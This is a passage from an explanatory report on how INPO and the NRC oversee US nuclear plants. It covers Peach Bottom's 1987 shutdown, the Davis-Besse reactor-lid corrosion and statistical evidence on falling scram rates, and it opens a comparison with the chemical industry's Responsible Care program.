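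A series of databases later replaced NPRDS. The acronyms in a recent Idaho National Laboratory study indicate that these were, in order, the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange, the INPO Consolidated Events Database and today's Industry Reporting and Information System. The current system's data go back to 1997. According to the NRC's *Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS)*, the agency uses the data to estimate how likely important equipment is to fail, but because the data are proprietary, it shares its database only with its own staff and with INPO members that operate plants.

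INPO and the NRC depend on each other's information. INPO screens the reports that the law requires, and the NRC uses failure data that plants give to INPO. The public can search the legally required reports but not the failure data.

### Lessons that plants did not use

On 22 and 25 February 1983, circuit breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open automatically when they should have released the control rods and shut down a reactor. Westinghouse had warned about the problem in a 1974 technical bulletin, after an earlier event at another plant, but Salem had not added the advice to its procedures.

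A committee of 56 utilities, supported by INPO staff, considered what to do about such lapses. NUTAC's *Vendor Equipment Technical Information Program* (1984) concluded that plants had enough information but that the systems for sharing it did not work together. It also said the Salem failures would probably not have happened if INPO's systems had existed in the early 1970s. That may be right, but the utilities had an interest in saying so, because they were offering INPO's systems as their answer to new NRC requirements. By 1983, SEE-IN had been running for about three years, yet it had not brought the old warning to Salem's attention in time.

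The committee was more critical of the quality of the data. It found that failure reports often gave only sketchy accounts of what had gone wrong, even when the plant had investigated in detail. INPO's methods for spotting trends were also largely subjective and depended on an analyst suspecting that a trend might exist.

More reports would not necessarily have helped. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required utilities to keep unimportant information from burying what operators needed to know. INPO's screening and color codes helped, but plants also received NRC notices and supplier bulletins, and someone at each plant still had to recognize which documents mattered there.

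This remains a common problem. The National Operating Experience and Learning Group (2015), a British industry body, wrote in a guide that many if not all investigations find the event could have been prevented by effective use of earlier experience from elsewhere in the industry. Investigators look for missed warnings after an event, and nobody investigates the accidents that a warning prevented. The group's observation therefore shows that lessons often go unused, but not what share of them do.

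### Failures that plants did not report

In 2011 the NRC's internal watchdog looked for missing reports to the NRC, not to INPO. A licensee event report generally covers an actual loss of a safety function. A separate law requires plants to report defects in safety equipment that could cause a serious hazard, even if nothing has happened yet. If one of several backup pumps fails because of a manufacturing defect, the others may keep the system working, so the plant may not have to file an event report, even though any other plant with the same pumps would want to know about the defect.

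The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) described how NRC staff reviewed ten months of event reports and found 24 that pointed to possible defects the plants had not reported as such. The auditors searched a slightly different period themselves and found 11 apparent cases. NRC staff agreed with them on five, and either disagreed or could not tell on the other six. Even experts reading the reports often could not settle whether a plant should have reported a defect.

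The auditors also read three months of control room logs from three reactors. They estimated that for every safety-related component failure a plant reported, several others did not meet the threshold for an event report. Three reactors are too few for a reliable industry-wide rate, but the finding shows how much the NRC could miss if it relied on event reports alone.

The auditors blamed contradictory and unclear rules, and the fact that NRC inspectors were not required to check whether plants reported defects. They did not blame fear of publicity. INPO argues that confidentiality makes people more open. It may encourage a worker to admit a mistake, but it does not help much if the plant doesn't know that it should report a defect, or if nobody checks. By 2018 the NRC Office of the Inspector General had closed all five of its recommendations. Outsiders cannot audit INPO's database in the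 same way because they cannot see it.

INPO has made its data more consistent since then. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that all the plants INPO works with, including those abroad, had started reporting the same data about three years earlier. In 2020 INPO set out to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to more serious ones, within ten years. Place said the industry had beaten its target every year. That is encouraging, but the number could also fall if plants became more reluctant to classify events as consequential, so it is good evidence of improvement only if INPO checks the reports as well as counting them.

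INPO now uses AI to tag incoming events by keyword, which helps its staff track trends. It is also working with two other industry organizations on a language model that would draw on more than 40 years of INPO's data, the two organizations' research and the NRC's records. The model could help an engineer find a forgotten warning such as the 1974 bulletin on Salem's breakers. It might have made less difference at San Onofre, where the engineers had already read the industry's advice on check valves and decided they were following it.

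## INPO and the Peach Bottom plant, 1987

Peach Bottom is a nuclear plant on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, downstream from Three Mile Island. In the 1980s Philadelphia Electric ran its two working reactors, which it co-owned with other utilities. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut both down because operators had been sleeping on duty. About a year later the company's two top executives had left, and many people credited INPO with their departure.

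INPO normally keeps its dealings with members private, but this case left a detailed record. On 11 January 1988 Pate, by then INPO's president, wrote a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board and attached 17 documents, including extracts from INPO's evaluations. A copy is in the NRC's public files. Pate wanted to show that INPO had warned the company in good time, so the letter is not a neutral history. But many of the attachments date from before the shutdown and so were written without hindsight.

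### What INPO had told the company

INPO's evaluators found in December 1984 that the plant was getting worse. They told James Everett, the chief executive, and John Austin, the president, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers also believed that their superiors might overturn any strong action they took.

INPO came back early, in December 1985, and gave Peach Bottom a 5, the lowest possible grade. The team had recorded 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. INPO had evaluated 44 plants in the past year, and only three others had done as badly. At the closing meeting, the company's managers successfully challenged four or five of the findings, and the discussion dwelt on those. Pate wrote to Everett afterward that even if a fifth of the findings were wrong, the rest (about 345) would be far more than at most plants. Everett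 replied that Pate had misread the meeting and that the company was already working on improvements.

In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom moved control rods incorrectly. INPO had warned every utility about this kind of error in December 1983 and followed with a significant operating experience report. The plant's training coordinator had put that report on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. INPO's investigator did not think training was a major cause, because the plant's courses covered the same material. Still, Pate went to Philadelphia to raise the matter with Everett and Austin.

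A small INPO team visited again that April. One member watched a shift technical adviser, whose post the NRC had required since Three Mile Island, kick an operator behind the knee so that his legs buckled. Another time, the adviser threw a pad of paper at the operator of a running reactor. Supervisors saw the horseplay and did nothing.

The NRC was giving similar warnings. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for errors by four operators and described the operations staff as generally complacent. That November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern. INPO had just evaluated the plant again and raised its grade to 4. The evaluators saw some progress, but they counted 23 findings that were new versions of old problems or left over from earlier visits, compared with 25 the year before and 26 the year before that.

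### The operators who slept

Six engineers from General Electric, rather than INPO or the NRC's own inspectors, exposed the sleeping. The company hired them late in 1986 and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's management, without result, and then went to the NRC.

The NRC's investigators quickly confirmed the reports. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that operators had at times slept, played video games, read material unrelated to their work, or left the control room area unattended. (Stello, who had argued over the hydrogen bubble in 1979, now headed the NRC's staff.) The agency closed the plant because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run it safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report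 on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

Witnesses made worse allegations in the company's own interviews. At least one described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and at least one described a time when only one person was there while the reactors were running. Others mentioned rubber band fights.

Pate attached INPO reports from before the shutdown, which describe horseplay and unauthorized reading but not sleeping. INPO scheduled its evaluations in advance and the plant prepared for them, so an operator was unlikely to doze off in front of the team. The General Electric engineers, by contrast, worked alongside the operators for months. NRC inspectors were at the plant all year and had a better chance than INPO of noticing. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, one of them saw an operator dozing in 1985. The NRC did not charge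 the company with a violation.

### The recovery plan

In April 1987 Everett asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of four managers from other utilities and one of its own officials. The panel was supposed to advise on the plan for restarting the plant, but the company sent the plan to the NRC on 7 August without properly reviewing it with the panel first.

Pate criticized the plan before a committee of the company's board on 28 August. He acknowledged that it contained useful steps and might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart. But he predicted that the improvements would not last, because the plan put most of the blame on the plant and left corporate headquarters unchanged. It required operators to undergo psychological assessments and promise to follow a new code of conduct, and it put a quality inspector on every shift to watch them. The operators could fairly ask why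 their managers did not need psychological assessments too. In Pate's experience, operators were much the same at every plant, so if a whole workforce behaved this badly, the cause was probably its management.

The company pointed out that its newer plant, Limerick, was doing well under the same headquarters, and argued that Peach Bottom was the exception. Pate thought Limerick was the exception, because utilities tended to staff new plants with their best people. Two plants are too few to settle this, but the company's consultants gave Pate some support. On 10 September Austin told Pate that the consultants had found no problem at headquarters. The next day the president of the consulting firm told Pate that the trouble did start at headquarters, and that Everett and Austin had known for weeks that this was the consultant's view.

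The NRC also had doubts. Its regional administrator had sent the company many questions about the plan four days before Pate spoke to the board committee. On 14 September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told Everett and Austin at a public meeting that their corporate management problems were as serious as those at the plant. The trade newsletter *Inside N.R.C.* quoted him as saying, "I need to see results." Austin later told a member of INPO's panel that the meeting had gone about as expected.

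INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in September, during the shutdown, and returned it to grade 5. In October the company announced a reorganization that left mostly the same managers in the key positions. When an INPO team presented more criticism at the end of that month, Everett asked, in effect, why it was telling him this when the company had just reorganized.

### The letter and the departures

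In early December INPO asked to see what the company's internal investigation had found, and the company refused. Pate called Austin and insisted that INPO, as a safety organization, had a right to know. After a long conversation, Austin agreed to let one INPO official read the material at the company's headquarters. The official found a stack of interview records about seven inches thick, with no summary or conclusions.

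In his letter of 11 January, Pate called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he directed most of his criticism at their superiors. The operators, their supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs or faced other penalties, while apparently nobody at headquarters had. Pate told the board committee that the company needed to hold its senior managers accountable and bring in enough outsiders, not just one new executive, to change how it worked.

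Pate enclosed copies for every director. INPO also asked Everett to share the letter with NEIL, the plant's other owners and the most senior people at the NRC.

The company sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. Its covering letter maintained that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but also said the chief executive and other senior managers accepted full responsibility. Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism had become public, according to Three Mile Island Alert. Two weeks later a neighboring utility lent the company an experienced nuclear executive, Corbin McNeill, to run its nuclear operations. On 7 March the company announced that Joseph Paquette would become president and that Everett would retire after the annual meeting on 13 April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

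Paquette succeeded Everett as chief executive and soon confirmed to the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary (NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988)). That August the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million. By March 1989 the company had replaced managers at every level, from shift managers to the chief executive, and about half of the replacements came from outside. It had also stopped promoting people by seniority. NRC inspectors saw no major obstacle to restarting the plant, though they expected employees' attitudes to take longer to change. The first reactor restarted that spring, about two years after the shutdown, and the second late that year.

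### Whether INPO or the NRC forced the change

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which in 2011 proposed a body like INPO for the oil industry, presented Peach Bottom as the case in which INPO proved its power. According to the commission, INPO's inspectors reported employees sleeping on the job, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant.

Pate's letter does not support this. Pate had every reason to claim credit, but attributed the order to reports of sleeping operators and said it was the General Electric engineers who had gone to the NRC. The NRC later said it had acted on its own earlier assessment of the plant and "other pertinent information". INPO may have contributed to the NRC's general concern, but there is no sign that it triggered the shutdown.

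In a footnote citing Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, Trout instead claims that INPO "orchestrated the firing" of the company's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the NRC. Formally, Austin resigned and Everett retired, though both were clearly under pressure. INPO openly asked the company to share Pate's letter, and the company itself sent it to the NRC, so "leaking" is also the wrong word.

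The NRC also knew about the sleeping without INPO's help. Its investigators completed their report on 9 December, with the findings and exhibits of the company's own investigation attached, and INPO's official read the company's material the next day. People at the NRC and on INPO's panel did talk privately, and in September a senior NRC official called a panel member to complain about the recovery plan. Others may have passed information to the NRC, but the letter doesn't show that they did. Trout is right more broadly that INPO made the executives' position harder by making sure that the regulator, the insurer and the plant's other owners all read its criticism.

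Peer pressure may have removed a failing management, or INPO may have succeeded only because the NRC had closed the plant. The record up to March 1987 fits the second explanation much better. INPO had criticized the company for 27 months, and the plant had moved up only one grade. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept operating for almost 15 months after INPO gave it that grade.

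The NRC's fines and private meetings had changed about as little as INPO's letters had. The shutdown order was different because the company could not sell power from Peach Bottom again until the NRC was satisfied.

But nine months after the order, Everett and Austin were still in charge. Austin resigned 23 days after Pate wrote to the board committee. The directors could have dismissed the NRC's criticism as typical of a regulator, but it was harder to ignore when it also came from people who ran other nuclear plants. The timing doesn't prove that the letter was decisive, because Zech had already demanded results, and by late January the company was looking outside for someone to lead its nuclear operations. Even so, INPO probably made the executives leave sooner.

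At Peach Bottom, private peer review had failed for more than two years, and the executives left only after the company had faced federal authority, costly penalties and public embarrassment. People in the industry have often described INPO's influence differently. Claims Journal (2010) reported that INPO worked because of private peer review and the involvement of chief executives, not because of those three pressures.

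### INPO's sanctions since then

INPO put pressure on Philadelphia Electric in stages, going to the board only after years of trying to persuade the executives. Several of these measures later became routine, judging by the oil spill commission's description of INPO and by slides presented in 2011 at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Measure | At Peach Bottom | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade and extra visits | From 1985 | Routine for weak plants |
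| Pressure from other utilities' executives | Panel formed in April 1987 | The chief executive of a plant graded 4 has to explain it to the others |
| Going to the board | August 1987 and January 1988 | Part of INPO's formal follow-up |
| Informing the insurer | NEIL entitled to evaluations from 1984; INPO asked the company to send it the letter in 1988 | Grades affect premiums |
| Informing the NRC | INPO asked the company to do it | INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems |

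The insurance measure was weak in 1987. Since November 1984, NEIL had required the company to let it see INPO's evaluations, but nothing in Pate's letter suggests that NEIL threatened the company's coverage after the plant got a grade of 5. By 2011, plants with better grades were paying lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would also have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none had tried.

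Pate did not threaten to expel Philadelphia Electric from INPO. Expulsion would have made little sense, because INPO would have lost access to the plant that most needed watching.

It is hard to tell how often INPO has used its stronger measures since 1988. The slides list leadership changes and even shutdowns as possible results of its pressure, but give no cases. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, no plant had received a rating of 5 since the late 1980s. INPO may rarely have needed to go as far as it did at Peach Bottom, or may have done so without the public finding out. The public can follow the Peach Bottom case in detail only because INPO wanted the NRC to read its letter and the NRC kept a publicly available copy.

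## Davis-Besse in 2002 and the evidence on whether INPO improved safety

INPO had been evaluating plants for more than twenty years when, in early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The 1977 near miss had happened at this same Ohio plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls the discovery the most serious safety issue to confront the industry since Three Mile Island.

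### How acid ate through the lid

The lid is a carbon steel cap, 18 feet across and more than six inches thick, bolted to the top of the vessel. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it and connect the control rods to their drive mechanisms. The water in the first loop contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. Several nozzles at Davis-Besse had cracked and leaked water onto the top of the lid. The acid corroded the steel there, probably for several years.

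At the bottom of the hole only the vessel's stainless steel lining remained, about a third of an inch thick. Boric acid does not corrode stainless steel, but nobody had designed the lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. A Department of Energy summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, gives the hole a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. At the pressure at which TMI-2 normally ran, the water would push on 20 square inches of lining with a force of

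20 × 2,155 ≈ 43,000 pounds

The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

If it had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor through the lid. The emergency cooling system was designed for this kind of accident, and GAO thought the core would probably have melted only if the backup systems had also failed. But the backup cooling at TMI-2 had also worked until the operators cut it back.

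The workers found the hole by chance. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), they were repairing one of the cracked nozzles when their equipment began to behave oddly. As they removed the equipment, the nozzle tipped over and came to rest against its neighbor. Sound steel would have held it upright. When they cleared away the acid deposits, they saw that the hole had left the nozzle unsupported.

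Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC inspectors had concluded that evidence of the corrosion went back to at least 1998. Boric acid had clogged air monitor filters and built up on cooling equipment in the containment building. During the 2000 refueling shutdown, the NRC's resident inspector learned of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid. But the NRC's inspectors at the plant did not know what such deposits could mean, and they did not fully report what they had seen to colleagues who might have known.

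### The postponed inspection

In 2001, after another plant found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. A thorough inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel the reactor anyway. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise, under which the reactor shut down on 16 February.

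GAO found that the NRC's decision to let the plant keep running lacked credibility. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it used guidance written for license changes. Its staff at first concluded that the plant did not meet several of the safety factors in that guidance, and the agency did not explain why it overrode them until more than a year later. Its estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepts. One of the three consultants who checked the calculation for GAO was Pigford, who had told the Kemeny Commission two decades earlier that the NRC needed a numerical safety goal. The NRC had such numbers by 2001, but it did not act on them at Davis-Besse.

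FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for a deferred prosecution. It admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the agency that the plant could safely run past the end of 2001. A jury later convicted two people of concealing facts and making false statements, and acquitted a third.

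The compromise did not cause the hole, and an inspection at the end of December would have found it only about six weeks sooner. The more serious failure was that nobody had properly inspected the lid in the preceding years.

### What INPO and the NRC missed

The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" while the acid was probably eating into the lid, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. INPO's grade for the plant remains private. If its evaluators were more worried than the NRC, they still did not get the company to clean and inspect the lid in time.

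An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the NRC itself and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant operating experience. INPO's system for sharing incidents had existed since 1980 to ensure such follow-up. Engineers had known since the 1980s that boric acid could corrode reactor steel and that nozzles could crack. In 1993 the industry considered whether an undetected leak could badly damage a reactor lid. It judged this unlikely because plants would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed.

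Peer review is poor at catching this kind of mistake. A visiting evaluator can recognize a plant that has fallen behind the others, but no plant stands out when they all make the same assumption. The commercial incentive to keep running made the problem worse, because it often led Davis-Besse's staff to put off work that could have exposed the damage.

The NRC kept the reactor closed for two years, then made FirstEnergy hire an outside organization to assess the plant's operations every year for five years. Plants with at-risk reactor lids had to inspect the lid surface and look for cracks before any leak started. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. The recommendations led the NRC to set up an internal clearinghouse for operating experience, with a daily meeting to screen new reports,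 and to inspect plants for signs of a weak safety culture. INPO sent its members a significant operating experience report about the event and published a set of safety culture principles in 2004.

GAO was not satisfied and said the NRC still had no plans to get better at spotting early signs of decline, deciding when to close a plant, or checking that plants acted on the lessons of past incidents. But the new lid inspections were useful. In 2010, Davis-Besse's staff again found cracked nozzles during an inspection the NRC required, this time before the leaking acid could do similar damage.

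### Fewer emergency shutdowns

One bad failure does not show that INPO achieved little, and the absence of another Three Mile Island does not show that it achieved much. Since 1979 about 100 reactors have run for 47 years, or roughly 4,700 reactor-years, compared with about 400 before the accident. Suppose that the risk had never changed and that exactly one such accident was going to happen in the whole period. The chance of its falling in the first 400 reactor-years would be

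400 ÷ (400 + 4,700) ≈ 8%

So the clean record is some evidence that plants became safer, but luck could also explain it.

Researchers therefore study smaller events that happen more often. The most useful is the scram, or emergency shutdown. Something has usually gone wrong before a scram, and the sudden change stresses equipment that may then fail too.

The best study of the years around the accident is *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). It covers 5,349 runs through the end of 1991, each lasting from a startup to the next shutdown, at 47 reactors that were in commercial operation by 1976. Readers can calculate from its counts how many unplanned shutdowns began with a scram. For later years, the NRC published an industry-wide average in *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*.

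| Years | Reactors | Scrams per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 47 older reactors | 5.4 |
| 1980–1985 | same | 3.7 |
| 1986–1991 | same | 1.8 |
| 1999–2003 | whole industry | 0.6 |
| 2004–2008 | whole industry | 0.4 |

The NRC counted automatic scrams that occurred while the reactor was running, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others, but this difference could hardly explain a fall of more than 90 percent. The scram rate also varied from year to year. It was 0.75 in fiscal 2003 and 0.29 in fiscal 2008. Activations of emergency cooling and emergency power fell too, from 0.29 per reactor in fiscal 1999 to 0.14 in 2008, though they peaked at 0.42 in between.

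These averages can look good while one plant is in serious trouble. In fiscal 2002, the year the hole was found at Davis-Besse, the industry's scram rate was 0.44, its lowest since at least 1998, according to *Fiscal Year 2007 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*. Emergency systems also started up less often than in any of the previous four years. NRC staff found no statistically significant adverse trend in the industry's safety through fiscal 2004. Similarly, before the 1979 accident, TMI-1 had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage among the 47 reactors in the study by David and colleagues, even though it had the same valve flaw as its twin, TMI-2.

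Plants also spent much more of the year producing electricity. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a percentage of what it would generate at full power all year. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* puts the industry's capacity factor at 48 percent in 1971 and at an average of 90 percent over the decade to about 2011. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO, reports a closely related measure, the share of its potential output that a plant was able to supply. This stayed at about 91 or 92 percent at the median plant from 2007 to 2014.

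### Which plants improved, and when

Simple counts exaggerate how quickly plants improved. After Three Mile Island many reactors spent long periods shut down for modifications, and a reactor that is not running cannot scram. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment while a reactor was running. Their model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(α + βx)

Here *t* is the time since startup, and h₀(t) is the pattern common to all reactors, which tend to have more trouble in the first days of a run. The number α differs for each plant in each period, so it captures how good or bad that plant was at the time. The term βx adjusts for recent refueling, the length of the last outage, and a reactor's first year in service.

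By this measure, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–1985 than in 1976–1979, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 27 percent. By 1986–1991 it was 49 percent lower, with an interval of 44 to 54 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came at least six years after INPO's founding.

The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved the most. Of the 15 riskiest, 12 became significantly better, compared with three of the 15 least risky. No plant became significantly worse. The two reactors at Peach Bottom were among those that did not significantly improve.

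Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing real has changed, so some of the worst plants might just have had bad luck in the 1970s. The paper rejects this explanation for a fairly strong reason: the unusually good plants should then have become worse, and they did not. However, the gap between plants remained large. In the last period, the worst plant was still more than eight times as likely as the best to have an outage at any given moment.

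Management probably explains much of this gap. At ten of the eleven sites where one utility ran two or more of the reactors, those reactors had similar risk and improved by similar amounts. Most reactors that shared a site were also of the same age and design, which could also explain the similarity. Still, the pattern is consistent with INPO's practice of taking its findings to a utility's top executives.

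### When safety pays

A plant that avoids scrams is safer and also earns more. Place told Camacho that recovering from a simple scram cost about $10 million. At that rate, a reactor with 5.4 scrams a year would lose about $54 million, and one with 0.3 would lose about $3 million.

The figure may be on the high side. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour earns

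1,000 × 24 × $50 = $1.2 million a day

so $10 million is equivalent to more than a week of lost sales, while many unplanned outages in the 1996 study lasted less than a day. David and colleagues put the savings much lower. The 27 plants that improved significantly lost 125 fewer days a year between them, which saved $48 million in replacement power, or about $1.8 million per plant. That estimate is in the prices of the 1990s and leaves out repairs. Even the low figure gave a company a reason to welcome advice on preventing scrams.

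How much a company gained depended on who paid for an outage. A utility whose rates were based on its costs could often pass part of the expense on to its customers. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

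Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect of sale = change at sold plants − change at unsold plants

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all plants alike, such as a new NRC rule. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that pointed to a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman warns that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The evidence that competition did not make the plants more dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them safer. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10 percent rise in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter,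 so the safety result was not a side effect of running less. In a 2011 version of the paper, they valued the gain in performance at about $2.5 billion a year.

INPO evaluated both sold and unsold plants, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The result points to a separate cause, the profit from keeping a reactor running. It also shows that safety could hold up without every INPO member being a local monopoly. But these companies still sold an identical product with much the same technology, and the NRC could close any of their plants. Hausman stresses the NRC's power because the law limits owners' liability, so profit alone gives them too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. An owner about to close a plant for good may also see little point in repairing it.

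Profit and safety can also conflict directly. Preventing a scram saves money within months, but shutting down to look for a crack costs money immediately and may find nothing. FirstEnergy preferred to wait and inspect during an already scheduled refueling shutdown, and the reactor then earned nothing for two years.

Routine maintenance raises a similar problem. Plants now take apart some safety equipment while the reactor is running, so they spend less time shut down. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out in *Nuclear Maintenance* that this equipment would be unavailable if an accident happened during the work. Good maintenance makes the equipment more reliable afterward, so the practice may be worthwhile overall. But a higher capacity factor does not by itself show that a plant has become safer.

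### How much of the improvement was INPO's

INPO and the NRC began their reforms at almost the same time and worked on many of the same problems. Both made fewer scrams an explicit goal. Both also pushed the industry to expand training, INPO through accreditation and the NRC through stricter rules. The industry's training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and the number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988, while the number of reactors grew by only two-thirds.

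David and colleagues could not separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. They refer to "NRC-led efforts" in their summary, but in their discussion they credit both organizations and say the results cannot settle how much the reforms achieved. They also point to the NRC's long shutdowns of badly run plants in the late 1980s, which gave other weak utilities a strong reason to improve. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment in stricter federal regulation. The dates would fit equally well if a researcher treated the same years as an experiment in INPO's peer review.

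Experience may also have contributed, as staff learned how to run the plants and fix their early faults, but it is a poor explanation on its own. Staff usually learn fastest when a plant is new, and these reactors improved faster after 1985, when most were in or near their second decade. Better instruments also helped, because they set off fewer scrams when nothing was wrong.

Closures could improve an average without making any plant safer. If nine plants have one scram a year and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and closing the tenth plant cuts it to one. The 1996 study largely avoids this problem by comparing each plant with its own past, but the NRC's later averages do not. However, the reactors that closed permanently in the 1990s included both Zion's two reactors in Illinois, which had been among the ten with the highest outage risk before 1980, and Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee,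 which had been among the ten with the lowest.

Ownership also became more concentrated, and by about 2012 three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity, according to Davis and Wolfram. In 1979 Babbitt had wanted to take reactors away from small, inexperienced utilities, and mergers eventually did some of this without a government order.

*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan 1998) is a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that simulates how information flows through INPO and the industry, and links this to an existing model of a utility. People sometimes cite it as direct evidence for INPO, and Camacho reports that it showed INPO's work leading to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The simulation can help work out how shared lessons could improve a plant, and how long that might take. But the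 size of the benefit depends on how readily the modeler assumes that plants learn, so the thesis is much weaker evidence than a comparison of real plants would be.

Even sympathetic accounts give INPO only part of the credit for the industry's improvement. PNNL, a federal research laboratory, says the success of the utilities' improvement program in the 1980s was "partly" due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, lists INPO alongside the utilities' own culture, a strong NRC and rules based on risk. Ellis, a former head of INPO, told an audience at Stanford that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

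INPO probably helped. The plants that most worried INPO and the NRC improved the most, the timing of the improvement fits reforms that took years to carry out, and INPO's advice on check valves led to maintenance programs that the NRC's notice had not required. But nobody can measure how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every American utility with a reactor in operation or under construction had joined by the end of 1980, which left no outsiders to compare with its members. If some of the new reactor startups begin selling power without joining INPO, researchers will have a comparison group for the first time, though small new reactors may differ too much from the old ones for the comparison to be fair.

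## Bodies formed after Bhopal, Chernobyl and Deepwater Horizon

Only about one in ten American chemical companies joined Responsible Care, the industry's program, and economists have compared them with the rest. Researchers have no such comparison group for INPO. Nuclear operators worldwide also formed a body after Chernobyl, as did offshore oil companies after Deepwater Horizon, but both bodies have less power over their members than INPO has.

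### Responsible Care

In December 1984 poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies introduced a program called Responsible Care soon afterward, and by 2000 the industry had versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1988, and the association's members ratified it in October 1989.

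Chemical companies had discovered, much as the utilities did after Three Mile Island, that they shared a reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

Members of the association had to take part in Responsible Care, but membership was voluntary. They accepted ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to set up, but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste but let each company decide how much to cut, and where. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

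At first, each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's stated policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the program, but it had never removed one. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited the penalties competing companies could agree to impose on one another.

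King and Lenox thought that badly run companies might join Responsible Care to hide behind its good name, and that members might do little beyond the paperwork. Other scholars argued that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new norms and shared know-how could change how companies behave even without formal penalties. INPO also uses all three, so Responsible Care gives some idea of how much they achieve without penalties.

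### What happened to pollution and accidents

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

A chemical's reportable quantity is the size of spill that a company must report as an emergency. It is 1 pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The study then compared each plant with what would be expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

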